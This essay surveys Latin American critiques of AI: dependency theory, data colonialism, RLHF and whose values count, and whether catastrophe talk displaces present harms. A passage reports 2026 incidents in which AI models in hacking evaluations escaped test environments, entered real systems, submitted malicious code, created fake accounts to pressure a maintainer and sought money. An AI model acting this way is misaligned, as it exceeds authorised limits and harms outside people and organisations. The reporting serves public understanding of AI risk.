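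Molina-Bailon and Mazziero's 2026 article, *Hacia una mirada de la (in)madurez de la inteligencia artificial*, gives the most direct reading of AI as dependency. They object to the regional AI index because it treats heavy use as a sign of maturity. In their view, a mature region would also be able to regulate the infrastructure on its territory and to design, train and audit its own models. By this definition, Latin America's high share of visits to AI sites may be a sign of dependence. They say the region supplies behavioural data, customers and annotation workers, and imports both the models and the rules about what those models may do.

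Spanish makes up about 4% of the training data of frontier models and Portuguese about 2%, according to figures from CENIA. In one hypothetical example, a student in Quito asks a chatbot to explain Latin American inequality and gets an answer based on Rawls, Sen and Piketty, with no mention of Prebisch or Cardoso. Varsavsky would have recognised the complaint. The region's data also gives it little bargaining power, because companies that could no longer use any text in Spanish or Portuguese would still have some 94% of their material.

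A state can set conditions for selling a service at home even if the service runs in data centres on another continent, so Molina-Bailon and Mazziero go too far when they say that it cannot legislate about what happens in those data centres. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024, and the company complied with the court's orders within six weeks. Ardissom de Souza (2025), in *Data centres or data colonies*, identifies another source of leverage, which is that only the state can grant the permits, water rights and grid connections that large data centres need. He warns that dependence will grow if governments use that power merely to attract investment.

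Brazil has had trouble acting on this. Its AI plan of August 2024 aimed for relative independence from American technology companies, but openDemocracy reported less than a year later that little of that goal remained. Still, a scholar interviewed in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026) says that Brazil, though dependent on foreign infrastructure, is not a complete digital colony and is in better shape than most of Latin America. This is consistent with Cardoso and Faletto's view that dependency differs between countries.

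### Capacity before safety?

These writers provide most of the premises for an argument against prioritizing frontier safety. A few countries build the most capable models, and people there write most of the rules for them. Rule-makers tend to protect their own industries, so safety rules will probably make it harder for other countries to catch up. A region that can neither build nor inspect the models has to accept the rules as they are. The conclusion is that Latin America should build its own capacity before worrying about frontier safety.

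The claim about who writes the rules is only partly true. The European Union builds few frontier models, but it could pass the most detailed AI law of any large market because companies want to sell there. Not all safety rules hold newcomers back, either. A law that applies only above a very high computing threshold would spare universities, whereas a ban on publishing model weights would hurt them. A rule can also serve the people who wrote it and still protect others. The 1963 nuclear test ban suited countries that had already tested their bombs, but it also stopped the signatories from releasing fallout into the air everyone breathed.

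The advice to build capacity first rests on dependency theory, which has a mixed record. South Korea was poorer than most of Latin America in 1960 and is now richer than any country there, though it relied heavily on American and Japanese markets and technology. That is strong evidence against Marini's view that dependency can only produce more dependency. Cardoso's version is consistent with South Korea's growth, but it predicts much less. Policies aimed at independence have also had mixed results. Brazil reserved its market for small computers for national firms until the early 1990s, and Brazilians paid high prices for outdated machines. Argentina did better with nuclear technology. INVAP, a state company that grew out of Sabato's atomic energy commission, won a contract to build a research reactor in Australia.

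Cost is a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and frontier models have become more expensive since. Latin America has far too little computing power to train one. Less ambitious projects also cost money. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, argues that national controls on cloud and AI raise costs and slow growth. Benotti told Massare that the idea that local AI is expensive is a lie, because so much software is open, but she was talking about automating routine work and adapting existing models to a variety of Spanish. She is probably right about those uses, but they would not give the region a frontier model or the power to block one.

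Open models from China are a cheaper option. Once a ministry has downloaded one, no company can switch it off or raise its price, as it could with a rented service. But the ministry would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version, and they could stop publishing. Borrastero and Juncos (2023), at Córdoba, include Eastern as well as Western companies in the technology oligopoly that they say promotes Latin American dependence. The regional project Latam-GPT has a similar problem with an American supplier, since its developers built it on Meta's Llama 3. One member of Musello's group compared dependency to a film rather than a photograph, because the centre moves and the periphery adjusts.

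The most serious objection is that owning a model does not make it safe. The dam that collapsed at Brumadinho in 2019, killing 270 people, belonged to Vale, a Brazilian company. A Latin American model trained by the usual methods could pursue the wrong goals like any other, and criminals could misuse it just as easily, for example to extort people in Honduras. *Critical Vulnerabilities of AI in Latin America* (Dobles Camargo, 2025), which compares six countries, lists the use of AI by organised crime among ten weaknesses that could erode democracy and deepen technological dependency.

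Safety requires some capacity, but much less than building a frontier model. Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, needs pharmacologists to decide whether to approve drugs invented by foreign companies, but Brazil doesn't need to develop its own version of every drug. Fernando Schapachnik, who signed the same 2023 regional declaration as Benotti, made this comparison when he told Massare that AI systems should undergo validation before release. AI regulators would be in a weaker position than Anvisa if developers let them use only a chat window, so they would have to bargain for more access, preferably together.

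Latin America has a precedent for overseeing a dangerous technology with its own experts. By the end of the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, though neither had built a bomb, and each had reason to worry about the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. They could staff it because they had trained their own nuclear engineers.

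## Data colonialism

Data colonialism is the thesis of the British sociologist Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born media scholar Ulises Mejias that taking data from human life for profit continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources. While dependency theorists compare economies, Couldry and Mejias start from what companies do to people, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Latin American critics of AI often borrow the term, sometimes for complaints that have little to do with data.

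### From land to data

In a 2024 interview with D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books, Couldry and Mejias described data colonialism as an emerging social order built on a new attempt to seize the world's resources for the benefit of elites. Mejias defined it more fully in August 2026, telling İLKE Vakfı, a Turkish foundation, that companies continuously appropriate the data of people's lives to enrich a small elite and build new forms of social control. He denies that "colonialism" is a metaphor here, arguing that colonialism has always served to dispossess people and turn what they had into the coloniser's wealth, though its methods have varied.

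In *Interview with Nick Couldry*, published in a Brazilian journal, Couldry explains to Alves and Morato how data colonialism works. A company first converts part of life into categories that a database can hold. A courier's afternoon, for instance, becomes a list of positions, delivery times and customer ratings. Couldry compares this to Marx's account of how an employer turns work into standard hours with a price. But Marx was writing about the workplace, and people also produce data while resting or chatting with friends. Couldry and Mejias therefore write of "data relations" alongside labour relations, and call the platforms that companies design to collect data "data territories".

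Mejias thinks AI has made the pattern plainer. Developers first gathered what was already on the internet, including Wikipedia entries, videos, books and music, mostly without asking or paying. They now also want a continuous supply of data from people's conversations with their devices, their driving and their health records. He complains that a person who downloads a book illegally is called a pirate, while a company that does so on a vast scale often faces no comparable penalty. That became less true in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

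### Quijano's coloniality of power

Couldry and Mejias draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano to explain how something colonial could persist in Latin America, most of which no European power has governed for two centuries. Quijano worked at ECLAC in the 1960s and took part in the dependency debates. His term "coloniality of power" refers to the hierarchies that outlived colonial rule. In an article published in English in 2000, he argued that the conquerors of America created race in its modern sense to justify their domination and used it to assign work. They enslaved Africans, forced Indigenous people into serfdom and largely reserved wages for whites. After independence, white minorities ran the new states.

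Quijano also argued that Europeans treated their own ways of knowing as universal and everyone else's as local or unscientific, according to Zhang and Lu's summary in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*. Couldry uses this part of Quijano's work most. He told Alves and Morato that colonial scientists often took existing knowledge from the colonies and reworked it into an abstract framework for ruling them, citing botany as a science that grew out of this. A company that sorts people into categories has a similar advantage, because it decides what anyone can learn from the results.

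Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism adopts only part of Quijano's. His is above all about race, whereas theirs applies to anyone with a phone, whatever their race. They answer that the damage falls hardest on the traditional victims of colonialism. That may well be true, but the theory does not guarantee it, so it has to be shown separately for each harm.

### Ricaurte and Tierra Común

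Paola Ricaurte, who teaches at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, has developed the argument about knowledge furthest. Her 2019 article *Data Epistemologies, the Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* examines the view that data reflect reality, that analysing data gives the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. Ricaurte regards imposing this view on people who do not share it as a form of coloniality.

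To illustrate her concern, suppose a welfare office scores families from tax, school and electricity records. A family that grows its own food and borrows from neighbours will barely appear in those records, and an official who trusts the score more than a home visit will misjudge what the family needs. More data might help, but gathering it would require the neighbours to start recording their loans.

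*Ethics for the majority world* (Ricaurte, 2022) describes three processes through which dominant AI systems can cause violence on a global scale. Datafication extracts and dispossesses. Algorithmisation puts automated systems between people and the institutions that govern them. Automation deepens inequality and displaces responsibility, as when an official blames the computer for a refusal. Ricaurte told El Cronista in Buenos Aires in 2024 that AI automates inequality and systemic violence. She uses "violence" very broadly, so comparing these harms with a pandemic or a war would require narrower categories.

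With Couldry and Mejias, Ricaurte founded Tierra Común ("common land"), a network of scholars and activists who oppose data colonialism. The founders told D'Alton that many of the most creative responses come from feminist, anti-racist and Indigenous groups, and that they want to learn from these groups. Ricaurte does not reject AI itself, and since 2021 she has led a Latin American feminist network that supports women-led teams building AI for local communities. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, the network will distribute $500,000 in its second phase, from 2025 to 2027.

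### Dependency, digital colonialism and data extractivism

Dependency is a relation between economies, whereas digital colonialism, as critics generally use the term, means that foreign firms control the infrastructure a country relies on, such as its cloud services and cables. *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial* (Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher, 2024) uses the legal scholar Anu Bradford's related notion of "digital empires", in which the United States, China and the European Union extend their power by exporting technology, companies and rules, with little need to control territory.

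Foreign control of infrastructure, the taking of personal data, and economic dependence can occur separately. If a hospital in Bogotá keeps encrypted records on Amazon's cloud and Amazon cannot read them, a foreign firm controls the infrastructure but takes no data about patients. A Mexican delivery company that tracks its couriers on servers in Mexico takes personal data without foreign control of the infrastructure. Google's records of what people in Ohio search for also fit Couldry and Mejias's definition of data colonialism, though Ohio is not a dependent economy. Moving the servers to Latin America might help the hospital, but it would not help the couriers, whose data is already stored in Mexico.

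The term "data extractivism" compares data collection to mining, in which companies dig up a raw material, refine it elsewhere and keep the profit. The analogy describes the profits well but the material badly, because copper exists before anybody mines it, while a courier's reliability score does not exist until a company invents one. Couldry and Mejias often write about extraction, but they also criticize the belief that data is a cheap, ownerless resource available for the taking, which they consider part of the colonial outlook.

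### Little about superintelligence

These authors say very little about existential risk. Mejias discussed AI at length in his August 2026 interview without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. The closest he came was a warning that the data companies now collect can be used to target civilians in war and to help destroy particular groups. He was describing a catastrophe that people would carry out using AI, rather than one caused by losing control of it.

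Couldry has come somewhat closer to the subject. In *The elite contradictions of generative AI*, Kessler and Couldry (2024) responded to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would radically speed up human progress. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, they objected that letting scientific and technological progress "colonize our future" would restrict people from asking what they are doing and why. They were answering Amodei's hopes and left open whether his fears are justified. Many people who share those fears would agree with their objection.

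Couldry's clearest comment on advanced AI comes from a keynote he gave in Bremen in October 2025, at least as recorded by Bruns (2025) in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Bruns's notes, Couldry said that AI is changing what society counts as expertise with hardly any debate, because debate focuses on distant and possibly unattainable visions of general AI. This is a form of the displacement claim, and the notes contain no evidence for it. Couldry also listed three prominent visions of AI: an engine of progress, a servant of humanity and an extractive corporate technology. He left out the view that AI could itself become dangerous, although Amodei had signed the extinction statement.

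He told Alves and Morato that AI is probabilistic prediction from patterns in huge datasets and that the name "AI" is a marketing term, and his doubts about general AI seem to rest on these claims. Prediction is a fair description of how developers begin training a language model, but it sets no obvious limit on what the model can do, which could include finding security flaws in a bank's software.

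Couldry's own long-term worry is dependence. The publisher's description of Couldry (2026), *Predatory AI*, announced for late November, warns against giving corporations "the power to define the future direction of the human mind". The advertised chapters cover intelligence, work, education and art. This worry overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but Couldry blames companies for making the wrong bargain with society, while researchers on gradual disempowerment fear that competition could produce the same result even if no company wanted it.

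### Whose values does "humanity" stand for?

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, whom Latin American activists and academics read widely, argues in *AI and the Epistemologies of the South* (2024) that AI's promoters present the perspective of a white, male elite as universal. He contrasts this perspective with the "epistemologies of the South", the knowledge that people have gained in struggles against capitalism, colonialism and patriarchy. Santos does not discuss extinction or superintelligence, but his argument gives reasons to be suspicious when safety researchers say, as they often do, that AI should follow "human values".

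Santos's most useful example is a hypothetical robot judge that applies the law with complete transparency and no bias. He asks what society would gain from it if the law itself were biased and arbitrary. The same question applies to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a model that follows instructions perfectly is no better than those instructions.

Critics of the word "humanity" argue that a model "aligned with humanity" will follow the values of one culture. People disagree about values, so anyone who trains a model to follow human values must select some or combine them by some rule. A few companies make that choice, and most of the leading ones are American. People with that much power tend to mistake their own values for everybody's, as Europeans did in Quijano's account.

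Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, provides a test. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers use those choices to train a second model to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's.

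Suppose a woman in Puebla asks a chatbot whether she should move her sick father into a care home. Raters compare two possible answers, one stressing her independence and the other her duty to him. If 70% prefer the first, its score will be about 0.85 higher. With enough training towards higher scores, the chatbot may give that answer nearly every time. Its answers would then barely reflect the preference of the other 30%, even though every rater's vote counted equally.

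The raters need not be American. Zhang and Lu point out that companies often send such work to countries where labour is cheap. In 2022, OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, and one was Brazilian, one Colombian and one Uruguayan. However, OpenAI wrote their instructions and selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers' judgements, so hiring a Colombian rater does not give Colombia much say in the rules that rater applies.

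Evidence from finished models only partly fits the argument. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers compared a language model's answers with international opinion surveys. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to its speakers' views. The model's answers therefore matched some populations better than others, but the split was not simply between North and South. National averages can also hide the views of groups within a country, such as Quechua speakers in rural Peru.

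Giving each culture its own model would also risk treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as fixed sets of preferences. Zhang and Lu warn against this because a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in insecure work may want quite different things, even in the same country. They propose giving more authority to the people most exposed to a system's harms, but do not say how to measure exposure or what to do when those people disagree. Mejias told İLKE Vakfı that training a model on national data does not make it sovereign if employers then use it to put people out of work.

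The argument is strong when it concerns what a chatbot should say about families, religion or politics, but weaker against research on loss of control. People in Puebla and San Francisco may disagree about care homes, but both need to be able to switch off a system that is attacking a hospital's computers. They disagree again when they have to decide who should have the power to switch it off.

### Is it really colonialism?

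One objection to the term "data colonialism" is that conquest killed people on an enormous scale, while most data collection hurts nobody physically. Couldry accepted part of this objection when Alves and Morato raised the question of force. Much of what people do on digital platforms is not violent, he said, because centuries of capitalism have taught them to accept terms they cannot negotiate. He does see violence in paying poor workers very little to look at obscene and brutal images all day. Those workers have a real grievance, but if colonialism only requires taking wealth from others on unequal terms, without conquest or foreign rule, the word also covers bad landlords and ordinary monopolies. Cecilia Rikap's account of intellectual monopoly explains the companies' profits without the concept of colonialism.

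Users also get something in return. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told the magazine D+C that these technologies are transforming many lives in poorer countries. Couldry and Mejias concede that they themselves may benefit from the system. People can gain from an unfair bargain, as Prebisch's farmers did when they got slightly richer but fell further behind. Still, the benefits make the comparison with colonial plunder harder to sustain, especially in the case of someone who runs a business through WhatsApp and would be worse off without it.

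Latin Americans also collect data on one another. Mercado Libre, founded in Argentina, uses sellers' records to decide whom to lend to. The region's states have been collecting data for longer. Smart (2025), in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, recalls that the dictatorships of the 1970s and 1980s used technology for surveillance and repression, in collaboration with American intelligence agencies. Quijano's theory can accommodate this, since he never thought independence had ended colonial hierarchies. But this makes national control of technology look like a much weaker remedy. Mejias accepts this and calls sovereignty a Western construct. He wants a "Non-Aligned Technology Movement", and says even public ownership of Google or Meta would achieve nothing if the companies kept operating as they do now.

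The most important objection for existential risk is that describing the people who give a warning does not refute it. Even if Californians define "humanity" too narrowly, a system that resists shutdown will also resist shutdown by Peruvians. The warnings also come from outside California. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group based in Kenya, is the lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

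Santos, who insists that he is not against science, writes that he needs scientific knowledge to go to the moon but Indigenous knowledge to understand the biodiversity of a rainforest. This distinction helps separate the questions about AI risk. Whether a model will try to escape its operators' control is a scientific question, which researchers can investigate by experiment in Lima as well as in London. Experiments cannot determine how much of that risk people in Lima should have to accept, and in exchange for what.

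## Does talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

If talk of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms, the effects should show up in opinion surveys, budgets and laws. Latin American critics tend to make this claim in passing, without checking it. They often add that the people who warn of catastrophe are rich technologists whom nobody should trust. That is a separate claim, because the technologists could be untrustworthy even if their warnings had displaced nothing.

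### The claim and its premises

Guillermo Movia gives one of the fuller Latin American versions of this critique in *A hombros de ¿delirantes?* ("On the shoulders of the delirious?", 2023). Movia, who works with the Bolivian digital-rights foundation InternetBolivia.org, writes about belief in artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He argues that technologists present this as the only place AI research could lead, when ideologies largely determine its direction.

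Movia criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. He also criticises longtermism, the view that future people could be so numerous that protecting them from the end of civilisation matters more than relieving poverty today. He says effective altruists began by asking people in rich countries to give to people in poor ones, but the movement then attracted donors with so much money that they turned to the problems of the future. Movia calls longtermism "a very useful philosophy" for answering the complaint that AI is already causing serious problems. He concludes that billionaires direct society's investments "thinking about future lives and not about current problems".

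In a footnote in *Dilemas sobre la Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina*, Barrera Rivera (2025) complains that apocalyptic messages about AI circulate widely while people rarely discuss sexist and racist programming. Barrera Rivera, who teaches at Costa Rica's National University, gives the example of a humanoid robot at a Saudi technology event that touched a journalist's bottom while she was presenting. He blames the biases of the people who programmed it.

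Both writers also worry about work. Movia says that automation destroys jobs and hides the people who keep automated systems running. Companies often hire these workers in countries where labour rules are easy to evade, pay them badly and expose some of them to disturbing material. He cites the American company Cruise, whose driverless cars in San Francisco needed a remote human's help every four to eight kilometres. Barrera Rivera lists accountants, journalists, librarians and others whose jobs may disappear. He describes a robot that cleans public toilets for $1,000 a month, about half the cost of a human cleaner. The pause letter also named job automation as a danger but did not mention data workers.

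Neither author sets out the argument step by step. It needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Catastrophic harms are too speculative to justify taking it.

Without the premise that catastrophic risks are speculative, the argument shows only that talk of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms, and such displacement can be justified. In 2020, for example, hospitals postponed routine operations to treat Covid patients, and few people called Covid a distraction from those operations.

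### What people worry about

Money and parliamentary time are limited, but public concern may not be. People who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe might worry less about biased algorithms, or they might become more suspicious of AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

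Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

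The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of displacement. One result from the second experiment supported the critics, as people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

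This result is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories make people forget present harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas newspaper readers see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a finance minister with a fixed budget has to prioritize.

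Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also all American or British. Displacement might be weaker in Latin America, where some people have first-hand experience of harms such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition. It might be stronger if newspapers there devote their limited AI coverage to translated stories about superintelligence and have no reporter covering AI at home. No large survey seems to have asked Latin Americans which AI risks they fear most. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that about half of Brazilian adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but that figure doesn't show what concerned them. A 2026 ranking of AI risks by civil-society groups reflects activists' priorities, which may differ from the public's.

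Some campaigners for stronger AI rules doubt that talk of extinction holds people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

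The displacement claim concerns more than public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

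### Money and laws

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, has the largest sum of money in this debate, and no digital-rights group in Latin America has comparable funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, reports that the institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. The paper dates this to 2024, when the press reported it, but the money came from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made in 2021.

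It is doubtful that this money would otherwise have gone toward reducing present harms from AI. Buterin gave even more of the same cryptocurrency to Covid relief in India that month, so he might well otherwise have given this money to another health charity. Movia's history of effective altruism also suggests this. If donors moved from present problems to future ones, the people who lost out were mainly those who would have received aid against poverty and disease, since data workers were never a high priority. In Latin America, foreign donors fund most of the few groups that work on catastrophic AI risk, so these groups take little from local budgets.

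In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a version of the claim common in the English-language press, which holds that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and focuses companies and politicians on the future. They consider this largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and much of the alarm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully.

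Much of that evidence concerns American law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. SB 1047 did not displace the other bills, although legislators spent months on it. In 2025 Newsom signed a weaker law on frontier models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots, so the legislature evidently had time for both.

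Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with discrimination and fraud as well as dangerous capabilities. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, people worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe both lost protections.

The critics have a better case in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on severe risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the government also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. The change displaced work on discrimination more than work on present harms in general.

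Latin American law offers little evidence that talk of catastrophe displaces present harms, because legislators there have done so little about catastrophe. Peru's 2025 AI regulation and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 mainly classify uses of AI by the risk they pose to people and their rights. The Brazilian bill mentions systemic risk, but no country in the region appears to have legislated on loss of control over AI.

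Critics could more plausibly argue that talk of catastrophe displaces present harms at international meetings. Swoboda and colleagues think it natural that the Bletchley summit concentrated on existential risk, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. That comparison works less well for countries that import AI. Many of the companies that pay for data work in Colombia or Venezuela are abroad, and an international meeting is one of the few places where Latin American governments can discuss the workers' pay with those companies' home governments. If catastrophe fills the agenda, Latin American governments lose that chance.

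*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, suggests another reason some harms receive little effort. Companies work on harms the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, and on problems that would make customers distrust the product. The paper leaves measuring these influences to later research. If it is right, companies neglect data workers because few laws protect them and few customers ask about them, and would neglect them even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

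### How speculative is the danger?

Even where talk of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms, the displacement might be justified. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that existential-risk claims lack "empirical warrant" and divert policy attention and funding. It recommends redirecting AI governance towards observable harms, such as job loss, bias and the concentration of computing power.

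*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses a danger only because it is unlikely. But the same arithmetic could justify spending on any imagined danger that is large enough, so people who warn of catastrophe still need evidence that the chance is not negligible.

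Some evidence on this question comes from incidents disclosed in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. Its models had been doing hacking exercises and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

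The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, found another case when it ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

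These events support part of the argument about loss of control, because the companies had trained models that pursued a task in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic judged the conduct in its four cases reckless, and found that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. One model also tried to obtain money to get past an obstacle, which is a small example of the behavior theorists of existential risk expect: seeking resources that are useful for almost any goal.

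The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems will resist human control. The testers had asked for a break-in and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. When its researchers replayed the most serious case with unambiguous evidence that the target was real, the model stopped.

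In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models had been low in July. The reviewers work for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But they thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

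A critic can fairly cite this review as a reason to put present harms first in 2026. But a risk that is low because models are not yet capable enough will not stay low by itself, since companies are working to make them more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

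Critics can therefore no longer dismiss serious harm from AI systems that exceed their instructions as speculation, though the charge still has some force against predictions of extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges recent versions of the argument that AI systems will seek power, and says that unprecedented concern among policymakers needs a correspondingly strong argument behind it. The 2026 incidents do not provide such an argument, but they do justify testing models before release and keeping the tests off the open internet, which is far less burdensome than halting AI development.

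Critics also have to apply the same standard to their own predictions. Data workers already face poor pay and disturbing material, but Barrera Rivera's list of vanishing professions is a forecast. Movia worries that AI will take people's jobs but also complains that companies exaggerate what it can do. Both can be true if employers accept worse work to save on wages. Still, the more jobs AI can really take over, the harder it is to dismiss warnings about its capabilities as hype.

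### The argument from origin

Movia also objects to who gives the warnings. He says the signatories of the pause letter, which he misdates to May 2023, wanted six months so that humanity "(that is, them)" could reflect on the dangers. He describes effective altruists as powerful people, usually white men, who take their success as proof that they know what is best for society. Barrera Rivera reports a similar objection to a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which Elon Musk signed. Critics suspected that its billionaire signatories mainly feared missing out on the business.

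*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the Global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", quoting an earlier work by one of its authors. The paper questions the decision to treat existential risk as the most important risk, but does not dismiss it.

The signatories' records give mixed evidence about their motives. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, only weeks before he signed the pause letter, so critics had good reason to wonder whether he wanted his rivals to slow down while he caught up. But that suspicion does not automatically extend to everyone who signed a letter. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

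People's motives for warning of catastrophe do not determine whether the warnings are true, but they matter when others have to take their word for it. In May 2023, a reader in La Paz who saw the extinction statement found one sentence and a list of names, with no evidence, so it was sensible to ask who the signatories were and what they stood to gain. By late 2026, the reader could also consult the findings of a British public body and the full record Anthropic had published of its most serious incident, and the signatories' wealth has no bearing on what the models did.

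Anyone who distrusts AI companies has as much reason to doubt that the danger is small as to doubt that it is large. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company has an obvious interest in reporting that its models pose little risk, and considerable control over what outsiders can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. It also had the right to veto the October review of misalignment, but redacted nothing from it.

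There are wealthy people both among those who warn about AI and among those who want to develop it faster. Movia devotes much of his essay to a rival movement, the techno-optimists, who want to develop AI as quickly and with as little regulation as possible. Marc Andreessen, a billionaire investor, wrote their manifesto. Movia thinks research continued after the pause letter mainly because people with such views run and finance the laboratories. If Musk's wealth discredits the pause letter, Andreessen's wealth discredits the manifesto too. Movia takes much of his case against AI companies from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by researchers mostly at American institutions, including Google. He is right to judge that paper by its arguments, and the warnings should be judged by their arguments too.

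Where the warnings come from matters more when deciding what to study and fund. A donor in California will probably think of pandemics before criminals in Honduras who use cloned voices for extortion, and can pay for years of pandemic research without hearing about the extortion. Movia objects that nobody elected such people to decide humanity's future, "unless we think that the market is a form of election". He wants AI designed in the Global South, based on other views of the world. That would give more people a say in which dangers come first, but they would still need to find out how likely each one is.

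## Algorithmic racism and facial recognition in Brazilian policing

Critics who want present harms to come first need evidence of how often those harms occur. Researchers and city officials have published a good deal of evidence on facial recognition in Brazilian policing. The software turns each face that passes a camera into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs of wanted people. If two lists are similar enough, an officer gets an alert. The police set the threshold for similarity. If they lower it, the software finds more fugitives but also flags more people who merely look like them.

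### What algorithmic racism means

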